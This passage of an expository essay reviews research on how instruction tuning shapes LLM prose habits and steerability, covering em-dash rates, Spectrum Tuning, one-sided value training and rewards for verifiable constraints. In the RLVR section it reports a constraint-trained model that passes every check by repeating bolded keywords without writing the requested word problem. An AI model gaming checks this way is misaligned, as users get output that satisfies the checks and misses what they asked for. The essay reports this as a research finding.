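The default style also appears when the user asks for very little new text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) asked models to make minimal edits to essays. The models still increased adjective use by 40 to 87 per cent and cut pronoun use by 31 to 56 per cent. People revising essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. Asking a model to lightly correct a personal essay may therefore make it noticeably less personal.

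Text that a model writes in someone else's style still carries traces of the model. When Gupta and Ishihara plotted the reviews that six models had written in the style of many different Amazon reviewers, the reviews formed a separate cluster for each model.

### The default depends on who does the tuning

Tuning reduced one model's use of em dashes and markdown (the simple markup that chatbots use for layout), which suggests that it does not push every model towards the same assistant style. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays each. The base version used 0.49 em dashes per thousand words and the tuned version used none. Headings, bullet points and other markdown fell from 28 instances to 5.

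The base version used only four em dashes in 8,186 words, so the drop to zero could be partly luck. But two tuned Llama models also used no em dashes in about 40,000 words of other essays. The drop in markdown is larger and less likely to be luck.

This result counts against the idea that tuning always adds dashes and layout, but it fits the reweighting formula, which amplifies whatever the reward favours. If Meta's raters or example answers favoured plain text, training would remove dashes as effectively as another company's training added them. Freeburg also measured eight published essays by people, which contained between 0.33 and 17.12 em dashes per thousand words and averaged 3.23. Tuned Llama's rate of zero is also outside that range, and never using a dash is as much a fixed habit as using one in every paragraph.

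Freeburg's theory is that models learn to use dashes from markdown in their training text, where dashes mark boundaries, and that tuning then strengthens or weakens the habit. He admits that this is difficult to test, since it fits both high and low rates of dashes. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke considers one of several rival explanations, that African raters brought the habit from their own English. He rejects it because em dashes made up only 0.022 per cent of words in a Nigerian dataset, about a tenth of the usual rate in English. Nobody has settled what causes the habit, but for control the cause matters less than whether a user can get rid of the dashes.

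### Telling a model not to use em dashes

A ban on em dashes is a clear instruction that a program can check, but for a long time ChatGPT couldn't follow it reliably. In *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that ChatGPT had repeatedly confirmed the rule and then broken it in the same conversation. Another selected a sentence and asked ChatGPT to remove its em dash, but the revised sentence still had one. Someone else recommended telling the model that a harsh professor would fail it for a single dash.

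Part of the difficulty is that small failure rates compound, as they do in a long list of requirements. If a 1,000-word essay has 60 places where a dash would fit, the model must keep the probability of a dash below about 0.2 per cent at each one to have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if users banned em dashes in their custom instructions (standing preferences that apply to every conversation), ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do", according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025). OpenAI was more cautious in its own statement, quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*, saying only that ChatGPT was now better at avoiding em dashes when told to. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* linked the change to the release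 of GPT-5.1 and noted that the default hadn't changed. Users replying to Altman posted examples of ChatGPT still using em dashes despite the instruction.

Those examples show that the fix was imperfect, but not how often it failed. In tests from early 2026, Freeburg measured rates, though he put the ban in the request itself and not in ChatGPT's custom instructions. He asked models for essays in three ways: with no instruction about form, with an instruction to write flowing prose without markdown, and with the same instruction plus "Do not use em dashes." The table shows em dashes per thousand words.

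| Instruction about form | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |

The ban and the markdown instruction together gave a good deal of control over GPT-4.1, removing two thirds of its dashes. But the remaining rate was above the average for the human essays, and if dashes occurred independently of one another, only about one 1,000-word essay in 50 would have none. In 5,000-word essays, the rate under the ban was even higher, at 6.97.

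Claude Opus 4.6 had a different problem. When told to avoid markdown, it also dropped nearly all its em dashes, although the instruction didn't mention them and an em dash isn't markdown. A writer who wanted plain paragraphs with an occasional dash would have to ask for both. In a larger test, the same instruction removed almost all markdown from the output of all 12 models, but its effect on em dashes ranged from none to complete removal.

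GPT-5.4's rate fell to zero under the ban, but this is weaker evidence of control than Claude's zero because GPT-5.4's default rate was already below the human average. The samples were also too small to rule out occasional lapses.

By September 2026, developers had largely removed em dashes from their models' default style. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports a study in which the marketing agency Graphite had ten models write articles on 9,974 topics that people had also written about. The prompt didn't mention em dashes or other signs of AI writing. Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per thousand words, and its successor, Opus 5.5, used 0.015, or about one per 67,000 words. Both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used them much less often than the human writers did.

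The rest of the default style changed much less. Graphite counted 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people, compared with 2,666 for Opus 5. New habits had replaced some of the old ones. For example, Opus 5.5 wrote "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5. Its overall word choice was 19 per cent closer to the human articles than Opus 5's, while GPT-6 Astra's was further from them than its predecessor's.

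Removing one well-known habit from a model's default style is therefore weak evidence that the style has become easier to control. Graphite gave every model the same prompt, so its figures can't show whether Opus 5.5 would use dashes for a novelist who likes them.

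## Does tuning make a model harder to steer away from its habits?

A novelist can ask a model to use dashes, but most of her style is harder to put into an instruction, so she may paste in a few pages for it to imitate. Tuned models follow instructions well, but two studies suggest that tuning can weaken their response to information that goes against their habits. One compares released base and tuned models, using examples in the prompt. The other trains models towards one side of a disagreement and measures how they respond when asked for the other side.

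### Two uses of examples

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish in-context steerability from using examples to draw out a skill the model already has, such as translation. For translation, almost any correct examples would show the model what to do.

The three sea stories are different because the right fourth story depends on which stories the writer pasted in. A test of in-context steerability therefore needs tasks whose right answer depends on who or what produced the examples.

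Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 such tasks from over 40 sources into a collection called Spectrum Suite. Many tasks consist of one person's film ratings, survey answers or preferences between chatbot replies. Others consist of interchangeable texts, such as haiku, or of draws from a random distribution. Each task has a description and a series of outputs, some of which are paired with an input, such as a survey question.

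The main measure is how much probability a model gives to the next real output after seeing the earlier ones:

loss(y_k) = −log p( y_k | z, y_0, …, y_(k−1) )

Here z is the description, y_k is the output to predict, and y_0 to y_(k−1) are the outputs already in the prompt. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives a person's actual survey answer a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gives that answer a probability of 0.1. The researchers averaged the loss over different numbers of earlier examples, from one to as many as the prompt length allowed. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they also recorded accuracy, which is how often the model's preferred answer was correct.

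The study compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. It tested each tuned model with three prompt formats and used only the results from the best one, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain the findings.

| Measure | Tuned version worse | No significant difference | Tuned version better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, steering tasks with fixed answers | 35 | 33 | 7 |
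| Loss, the same tasks | 61 | 11 | 3 |
| Loss, free-text steering tasks | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy, ordinary skills | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The paper lists 76 accuracy comparisons in the first row, but its counts add up to 75. The losses on the same tasks also add up to 75, or 25 for each model family, so 76 is probably a mistake. The eight standard tests of ordinary skills should make 24 comparisons, but the paper accounts for only 23. Neither discrepancy affects the overall pattern.

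Two of the seven accuracy gains came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, a task close to what tuning trains models on.

### Poor steering or overconfidence?

A model can make good use of the examples and still have a high loss if it assigns too much probability to its answers. For example, two models might each choose the right answer out of two 60 per cent of the time. If one gives its choice a probability of 0.6 and the other gives its choice 0.99, the first has an average loss of 0.67 and the second 1.85, because each of the second model's wrong answers has a loss of 4.6.

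Gemma showed a similar pattern in a task called the number game, in which the model is given a few numbers and predicts whether a particular person would say that another number belongs with them. The tuned version's loss was 1.80, against 0.705 for the base version, but its accuracy was slightly higher, at 65.6 per cent against 64.3. The number game is one of five tasks with fixed answers that the researchers set aside for testing. Averaged over all five tasks and the three model families, the tuned models' loss was more than twice the base models', while accuracy was almost the same.

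Tuned Gemma and Qwen were also worse calibrated than their base versions on all five tasks, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. Tuned Llama was better calibrated than its base version on four of the five tasks, and its losses rose much less. Overconfidence therefore probably explains most of the large increases in loss.

The accuracy figures are better evidence of poor steering, because they depend only on which answer a model ranks first. Across the whole collection, 35 significant falls against 7 rises would be hard to explain by chance. But the effect may be modest, since accuracy never changed by more than 7 points on any of the five test tasks. Averaging over different numbers of examples also makes it impossible to tell whether a model learns little from the examples or starts with a worse guess and learns just as fast.

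Free text has no accuracy score to settle the question. A model could give a low probability to the fourth story the writer wrote and still be able to write a convincing one in her style. Overconfidence is still a problem for her, whatever its cause, because a model that puts 99 per cent of its probability on consoling endings will almost never give her another kind, even if it ranks the alternatives sensibly.

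Sorensen and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to override. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a base model is equally likely to write a bleak or a consoling ending, and each bleak sample in the prompt multiplies the odds of a bleak one by 4. After three samples the odds are 64 to 1, so about 98 per cent of its stories end bleakly. If tuning has shifted the starting odds to 148 to 1 in favour of consolation, the same factor as in the earlier rhyme example, three samples produce bleak endings only 30 per cent of the time. A fourth sample raises the share to 63 per cent, and a fifth to 87 per cent.

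If that is the whole explanation, the writer just needs more samples, but if tuning also reduces how much the model learns from each sample, more may not be enough. Wang and colleagues found that extra samples of a person's writing hardly improved imitation, which fits the second possibility a little better but could have other causes.

### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on tasks like these instead of on conversations. Each training text contains a description followed by many outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. It has to predict the first one from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it does best by adjusting to the ones it has already seen. A fifth of the training texts omit the description, so the model has only the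 outputs to work from. Training is a single pass through about 38,800 texts.

The researchers then tested the models on data from sources not used in training. On tasks with fixed answers, the Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their accuracy was higher in 3, lower in 2 and not significantly different in 10. On free text, they matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons, beat them in 4 and did worse in 1. The method mostly preserves a base model's ability to adapt and somewhat improves how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

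The gains were larger in a test of variety. Models produced 100 outputs for each of 22 simple tasks, such as naming a colour, a car or a prime number. The table shows how many different valid answers they gave per task, averaged over the three families.

| Version | Description only | Three examples only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
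| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Base models needed examples to give many valid answers. Instruction-tuned models gave valid answers more than 70 per cent of the time but kept repeating them.

The researchers also tried starting Spectrum Tuning from the instruction-tuned models instead of the base ones. These versions produced 45.2 different valid answers when given a description and examples, more than twice as many as before the extra training. Their average loss on free text was 5 per cent above that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary instruction-tuned models. A fairly short period of further training could largely undo the effects of instruction tuning in these models. They all had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

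### Training a model towards one side

Released models differ from their base versions in too many ways for a comparison to show what makes them less steerable. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained their own models so they could observe how steerability declines during training.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural value. One question is whether a traveller should settle every detail of a holiday beforehand or keep the plans open. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, for 12 runs in total. They kept all the questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the other questions, to see whether the effects spread to new topics.

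The study used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI had already instruction-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, so for that model at least, the study measures the effect of further one-sided training rather than the effect of instruction-tuning a base model.

They checked each model throughout training in three ways:

- Default: the model chooses an answer with no guidance about which side to take.
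- Steering: the prompt states a principle, such as preferring flexibility, and insists that the model answer according to it.
- Recognition: the prompt states the same principle and asks which answer matches it, making clear that the model's own preference is irrelevant.

A model passes the steering or recognition test on a question only if it gets both sides' principles right, so a model that always picks the same side scores zero. The table shows Llama's results on questions outside the training set, averaged over the 12 runs.

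| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Passes steering | Passes recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

After one-sided training, Llama almost always chose the trained side, whichever principle the prompt stated. The results were about the same on work and family questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers to the topics it trained on.

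DPO had a similar effect, but how large it was depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a strong penalty (β = 2), GPT-4.1 mini still passed the steering and recognition tests more than 80 per cent of the time. With a weak penalty (β = 0.05), both rates fell below 25 per cent.

Preferences didn't have to be unanimous for RLHF to shift the default. With the weakest penalty, Llama chose the majority's side 93 per cent of the time when the reward model was trained on preferences split 75 to 25, and 92 per cent of the time when the preferences were unanimous.

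### Can't or won't?

The recognition test is meant to distinguish two reasons for ignoring a request. A model that passes recognition but fails steering identified the answer the user wanted but didn't give it, which the researchers call a "won't" failure. A model that fails both may be unable to identify that answer, which they call a "can't" failure. Most failures were "can't" failures, and refusal accounted for only a small share.

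Dierking and colleagues then took the final Llama models and trained them only on recognition questions, with both sides represented. Steering recovered fully on this test (last row of the table), although the training included no steering prompts. The models mostly kept their trained default, but in one of the 12 runs, the share of answers on the trained side fell to 35 per cent.

This is good evidence that a model can have a strong default and still be able to depart from it. But I think "can't" may be too strong. The one-sided training taught the models to pick a particular side whenever they saw two such answers. The recognition test uses the same two answers, so that habit could make them fail even if they could still tell the answers apart.

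The models' written answers support this interpretation. The researchers removed the answer options, had the models respond in their own words, and used an LLM judge to rate the responses from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully supports the requested side. Late in training, when Llama almost never chose the opposing side's option, its written answers still averaged 4.89 when the prompt asked for that side. That is well below the 6.28 before training but still above neutral, which shows that the models hadn't lost the other point of view altogether.

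Recognition and steering also don't always rise and fall together. Before training, Llama passed the steering test more often than the recognition test, so it must have followed both principles on at least half of the questions where it failed recognition. In a second experiment, with political survey questions, one-sided training reduced steering from 46 to 31 per cent while recognition rose from 13 to 33. Training on recognition then raised steering to 66 per cent, even though a loss of recognition couldn't have caused the earlier drop. The recognition and steering prompts share much of their wording, so part of the benefit may come from practice with similar prompts, as the researchers acknowledge.

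The recovery seems solid. Seven of the 12 repaired models put less than a fifth of their probability on the two answer letters, which makes comparing the letters less meaningful. But the other five put at least half of their probability on the letters and still averaged 95 per cent on steering. Written answers also recovered, and the usable ones had an average rating of 6.63.

### Setting the mix of defaults

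Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy for the narrow default itself. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that mix. In the ideal case, the share of answers expressing perspective s becomes

share(s) ∝ p(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α

Here p(s) is the share that ordinary reward training would produce, and q(s) is the target share. The weight α is the strength of the new penalty divided by the combined strength of that penalty and the usual penalty for drift.

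In the earlier rhyme example, reward training left the model rhyming 99.3 per cent of its poems. Suppose the developer now wants half of them to rhyme and adds a new penalty to push the model towards that share. If the new penalty is as strong as the old one, 92 per cent of the poems will still rhyme. If it is five times as strong, 70 per cent will. A mild penalty would therefore do little to change a strong habit.

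The researchers tested a version that applies the target to all relevant prompts together instead of to each one. A model could meet a target of rhyming half its poems by rhyming every poem about love and no poem about death, which wouldn't help someone who wanted an unrhymed love poem. In two preliminary runs, the method moved the mix of values closer to the target, but the researchers left measuring its effect on steering for future work.

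### Would the same thing happen to prose style?

Dierking and colleagues studied values, not prose style, and most of their tests involved choosing between two supplied answers, which is very different from writing a page in an unfamiliar voice. Spectrum Suite is a little closer because it includes free text, but much of it also concerns opinions, preferences and numbers.

To test whether the result also holds for style, researchers would need to train copies of one model towards opposite styles, such as consoling and bleak endings, on a limited set of subjects. They could then ask each copy for the other style on new subjects, sometimes with an instruction and sometimes with samples, and have readers judge the stories without seeing the prompts. A recognition test could show the model two endings and ask which is bleaker. The model might pass that test and still write a poor bleak ending,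 because choosing between two finished endings doesn't test its ability to write one.

The experiment should also include runs that mix ordinary instruction data with the one-sided examples. Commercial tuning covers a wide variety of requests, and some of that variety may protect a model's ability to change style. If style follows the same pattern as the written answers about values, the model would lose some of that ability, but much less than the multiple-choice results suggest.

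### Why stated constraints still improve

Sorensen and colleagues also tested the same three model families on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows constraints that a program can check. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.6 | 80.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.6 | 87.1 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 | 79.3 | 37.7 |

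So the tuned models that often adapted less well to examples were much better at following stated constraints. The most likely explanation is that tuning improves the kinds of control it rewards. Developers train models on large numbers of explicit requests, and answers that break a clear length limit tend to score badly. Presumably, far fewer training examples require a model to work out one person's habits from samples. In Dierking and colleagues' experiment, the one-sided training never rewarded the opposing answer. Under the reweighting formula, training does little to help a model follow a request unless the reward takes that request into account.

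This explanation also fits the two remedies that restored steering, Spectrum Tuning and recognition training, because both use examples in which the right answer changes with the context. If the explanation is correct, tuning doesn't have to reduce steerability, and models should be hardest to steer when a request is rare in the training data and conflicts with a strong default.

However, neither study produced a model with both strengths. Spectrum-tuned models scored about as poorly on IFEval as base models, and in a separate human evaluation they often ignored requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues think that writing the single best chat reply and covering a wide range of possible replies may conflict so much that developers need a separate model for each. They published no IFEval scores for the versions built from instruction-tuned models, although those were obvious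 candidates for combining the two strengths.

For now, the better choice of model may depend on what the user can provide. In the test of variety, base models given only a description produced valid answers less than 20 per cent of the time. Given a description and three examples, they produced about twice as many different valid answers as instruction-tuned models. Naming colours and cars is very different from writing fiction, but the writer with three sea stories could reasonably try them as examples on a base model, if she can get access to one and is willing to discard many failed attempts.

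## Does rewarding constraint satisfaction produce general control?

RLVR offers a fairly direct test of how far any improvement in control spreads, because a developer can reward a model for meeting one set of constraints and then test it on others. Models do improve on new constraints, especially ones that resemble those in training, but the training can make them worse at the task the constraints came with. There is much less evidence on whether the gains extend to mood or voice, which a program can't check.

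### How the reward works

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) took ordinary requests from the Tülu 3 training data and attached up to six constraints to each. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new types, such as starting every sentence with a given word or never using a word twice. The researchers kept a list of conflicts so that no request contained contradictory constraints.

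The model writes 16 answers to each request, and a short program checks every constraint. An answer's reward is

reward = Σ vᵢ × mᵢ × wᵢ

The sum runs over the constraints in the request. Here vᵢ is the result of checking constraint i, and the multiplier mᵢ and weight wᵢ let the developer make some constraints count for more. Training then adjusts the model by comparing answers to the same request, using the group's average and standard deviation, as in the length training described earlier.

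Suppose a user asks for a sad story about the sea with exactly five sentences, no "blue" and at least two uses of "harbour". The model writes four answers, and each answer earns 1 point for every constraint it satisfies.

| Answer | Constraints met | Reward | Reward relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful story | 3 | 3 | +1.41 |
| Sad story that uses "blue" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sad story with six sentences | 2 | 2 | 0 |
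| Sad story with six sentences and one "harbour" | 1 | 1 | −1.41 |

The average reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the first answer gets (3 − 2) / 0.71, or 1.41. No program checked the mood, so training makes the cheerful story more probable even though the user asked for a sad one.

### What the training added to Tülu 3

A model trained on IFEval's constraints should do well on IFEval, so Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test constraints that were not in the training set. It has 300 prompts, each combining a real user's request with one or two of 58 new types of constraint. Some are plausible requests, such as keeping the answer within a range of word counts. Many are closer to word puzzles, such as writing two statements for every question, using a French word every few words, or telling a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters of the alphabet in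 order.

The table shows scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each stage of its original training, and for two models the researchers made from the DPO version. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with another model's answers.

| Version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
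| SFT, DPO and the original RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| SFT, DPO and targeted RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| SFT, DPO and targeted RLVR with a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

In the original recipe, DPO accounted for most of the improvement after SFT. The RLVR stage added only 1.3 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench. The IFBench gain amounts to about ten of 300 prompts and could be partly luck. The targeted training raised scores far more, but it used many more constraint prompts (60,000 to 100,000 in most experiments, against about 15,000) as well as more varied ones, so the comparison with the original recipe doesn't show how much the variety helped.

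The paper's introduction gives the trained Tülu model's IFBench score as 45.9, but its tables give 44.6. The 45.9 figure is probably an error, because it matches the score of a trained Qwen2.5 model.

A gain of 19 points on IFBench is strong evidence that the model learned something beyond the particular constraints it practised. But the "unseen" constraints in IFBench are more like the training constraints in IFTrain than that label suggests. IFTrain includes writing a palindrome and not repeating words, while IFBench includes writing ten palindromes and limiting how often a word may appear. Both also include, in almost the same words, a requirement to place a keyword at a given position in a given sentence.

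Some of the biggest gains came where the training and test lists overlap. On IFBench's "words" category, which includes palindromes and limits on repetition, the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. But the counting category rose only from 45.3 to 53.1, even though the training set included plenty of counting constraints, so overlap can't fully explain the gains.

The IFBench gain also depended heavily on the training recipe. In a comparison of algorithms using about 32,000 prompts, the same kind of reinforcement learning raised the DPO version of Tülu to 89.7 on IFEval, close to the best result, but only to 30.6 on IFBench. DPO training on the same prompts reached 79.7 on IFEval and 29.3 on IFBench, so reinforcement learning's advantage fell from 10 points on familiar constraints to 1.3 points on new ones.

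### Variety and ranges

Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though IFEval's prompts never have more than three and IFBench's never have more than two. Longer lists may help because they train the model to meet several constraints at once, but they also give it more practice per prompt, which could also explain the improvement.

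The range of numbers in the constraints mattered too. In one setting, the model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a range separate from the test range consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range itself. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as the latter, and often better. If the model had learned a general skill of keeping to sentence limits, the particular numbers should have mattered little. This suggests that a developer who wants reliable control over short stories should include short limits in the training data.

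Leaving out all the length or keyword constraints from training lowered IFEval scores noticeably, but leaving out those on capital letters or layout made almost no difference. A model that has been through SFT and DPO may already be good at layout. The DPO version of Tülu met 94.2 per cent of IFEval's layout constraints before any targeted training, compared with 68.6 per cent of its length constraints.

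IFBench also has a version in which the model must rewrite a finished answer to meet a constraint. After targeted training, one tuned Qwen2.5 model scored 45.9 on the ordinary test and 71.7 on the rewriting test. This, like the better results from drafting first and counting down afterwards, suggests that a writer with an awkward formal requirement should ask for the story first and then for a rewrite that meets the requirement. The approach may not suit every model, because a version trained from the base model scored slightly lower on rewriting.

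### Where models stood in 2026

When IFBench came out in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent. By late 2026, Grok 4.3 led the ranking on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3 per cent, about one prompt ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9.

Scores varied more with the developer than with the model's general ability. Ai2 reported in May 2026 that recent Gemini models scored 77 to 78 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9, while Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models scored between 54.3 and 58.6. Yet Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explained that most laboratories don't train heavily for this kind of instruction, and that performance on it rarely improves as a by-product of training on code or tool use.

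That explanation fits the Tülu results, in which a specific reward produced a specific gain. It also means IFBench is a poor guide to control over style. Claude Opus 4.6 fully obeyed the ban on em dashes in Freeburg's tests, and a novelist can't judge whether a model will keep a narrator sardonic from its ability to arrange words by syllable count.

Ai2 wrote that IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. The benchmark has also become less useful as a test of generalisation because its constraints and checking programs are public. A developer can train on them directly, so a score of 83 could reflect practice on those constraints.

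### When the constraint comes before the task

The targeted training lowered Tülu's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so the model remained almost as capable overall, but it gave answers that an LLM judge, and perhaps people, liked less.

Pyatkin and colleagues explain this as a change in priorities. When asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, many models write a usable recipe but break the rule, while a model trained on constraints tends to follow the rule at the expense of the recipe. In their most extreme example, the prompt asked for a word problem about the price of potted flowers, with at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold, which passes every check if there are enough repetitions, even without mentioning flowers.

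GPT-4.1 also rated answers to the benchmark prompts without seeing the constraints, and it preferred those from the model before targeted training. I find this less convincing than the AlpacaEval result. A recipe without repeated words will look strange to a judge that can't see the rule, so the ratings would penalise any model for following it. Most AlpacaEval requests contain no such rules, and the trained model still did worse on them.

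Their remedy is to add a general reward model, which scores how well an answer responds to the request:

- If the answer meets at least one constraint and the reward model scores it above 7, add 1 to the reward.
- If it meets at least one constraint but scores 7 or below, subtract 0.5.
- If it meets no constraints, leave the reward unchanged.

The threshold of 7 is about this reward model's average score. In the sea example, a string of keywords that passes all three checks would now get 2.5 (3 − 0.5), while a good story that misses one constraint would get 3 (2 + 1). A good story that meets all three would get 4 (3 + 1).

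The mixed reward brought AlpacaEval back to 31.6, recovering most of the loss, and IFEval stayed 5 points above its starting level. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the model as slightly worse at following constraints than the one trained without the preference reward. That description fits IFEval, but on IFBench the gain over the DPO version shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. The mixed-reward run used 1,100 training steps, and other settings may give a better balance.

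A preference reward can also bring back the default style. Suppose the reward model scores consoling endings higher whatever the user asked for, giving a bleak story 6 and a consoling one 8. The bleak story then loses 1.5 points relative to the consoling one, more than it would lose by breaking one constraint. A writer who wanted a bleak ending would be worse off than under the purely mechanical reward, which did not depend on mood.

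### Rewarding style with a judge

Rewarding a model for style requires a way to judge style. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge everything else, including style. Each part gives a score of 1 if the answer meets all the constraints it checks and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

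A sad five-sentence sea story that uses "blue" against instructions would get 0.5, and so would a cheerful one that meets every checkable constraint. A story that meets both the stylistic and the checkable constraints would get 1. Mood now counts for half the reward, but the model gets no partial credit within either kind of constraint, so missing one of four stylistic requirements lowers the reward as much as missing all four.

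Before training, the researchers tested several checkers on picking which of two answers followed an instruction better. This test is also called IFBench but is unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark. Programs alone were right on 60.6 per cent of pairs that differed in a checkable constraint and 13.2 per cent of those that differed in style or content. QwQ alone scored 31.5 and 48.1 per cent. The combination scored 61.3 and 48.1 per cent, better overall than either alone. But it still found the better answer in less than half of the pairs that differed in style or content, which makes it a weak source of feedback on style. Many of its failures were probably ties, in which it passed or failed both answers.

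Peng and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 on about 22,000 requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each. After training, the model met every constraint in 84.5 per cent of IFEval prompts, up from 68.4 per cent. Its scores also rose on two benchmarks that cover a wider range of constraints, from 62.0 to 68.6 on FollowBench and from 63.0 to 72.0 on CFBench. Removing either the programs or the judge from the reward made the results notably worse.

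AlpacaEval also rose, from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues had seen it fall. The judge may not explain the difference, because the starting points were also very different. The SFT version had never been trained on preferences, so it had a lot of room to improve, and it still scored far below the finished Tülu 3, which got 39.9 in the same tests. When Peng and colleagues trained a small reasoning model in the same way, its AlpacaEval score slipped from 16.6 to 15.5. Nobody in these two studies tried the combined reward on a model that already had a good AlpacaEval score, the kind of model on which Pyatkin and colleagues saw the drop.

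A judge can also give written feedback as well as a score. When a model trains on groups of answers, it learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by having a judge write a critique of each failed answer. The model reads the critiques and the failed attempts together and writes revisions, and a successful revision can replace one of the failures.

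On a creative writing benchmark, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 54.0 to 66.2 out of 100. Having a judge score answers against a checklist written for each prompt did slightly better, at 68.1, although the critiques had a higher average across all the benchmarks. An LLM judge did the scoring here too, and the test measures quality, so a model could improve on it without becoming easier to steer.

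### The copy-and-paste shortcut

Training on style also needs a large supply of requests. Peng and colleagues created theirs by having a language model read existing answers and list constraints that each one already met, so every request can be satisfied. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) argue in *UNSPECIFIC* that this method also creates a loophole, because the constraints tend to repeat details of the original text and the model being tested can copy those details into its answer.

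One constraint made from a news article was to begin with high school students walking out of class across Alaska. A writer could satisfy it by copying the constraint almost word for word. Sharma and colleagues instead had a language model list constraints that two similar articles both met. For the same example, the resulting constraint was to open with students taking part in a protest, which lets the writer decide who the students are and where they protest.

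Constraints made this way can be too easy. When GPT-4.1 Mini was given only the main task, its articles still satisfied 50 to 60 per cent of the constraints, and 20 to 30 per cent of those drawn from a single article. Without this baseline, a benchmark would count these accidental matches as successes. The researchers replaced the constraints met by accident with harder ones and kept the rest.

They also checked each answer twice, once in full and once after a language model had cut it to a quarter of its length. A constraint that is still met in the summary is probably part of the main story. The table shows the share of constraints met in news articles, with 39 constraints in each request.

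| How the constraints were made | GPT-5 Mini, full text | GPT-5 Mini, summary | Llama 3 8B, full text | Llama 3 8B, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 89.7% | 48.4% | 50.7% | 15.2% |
| One article, easy ones made harder | 77.5% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 9.4% |
| Two articles | 95.1% | 65.7% | 57.9% | 27.7% |
| Two articles, easy ones made harder | 78.2% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 10.6% |

*UNSPECIFIC* highlights GPT-5 Mini's fall from 89.7 to 78.2 per cent. The whole fall comes from making the easy constraints harder, since using two articles without that step raised the score. The benefit of two articles is clearer in the summaries. With the harder constraints, GPT-5 Mini met about the same share in the full text whether they came from one article or two, but 46.5 per cent survived in the summary with two articles, compared with 35.5 per cent with one. For Llama, the difference is too small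 to mean much.

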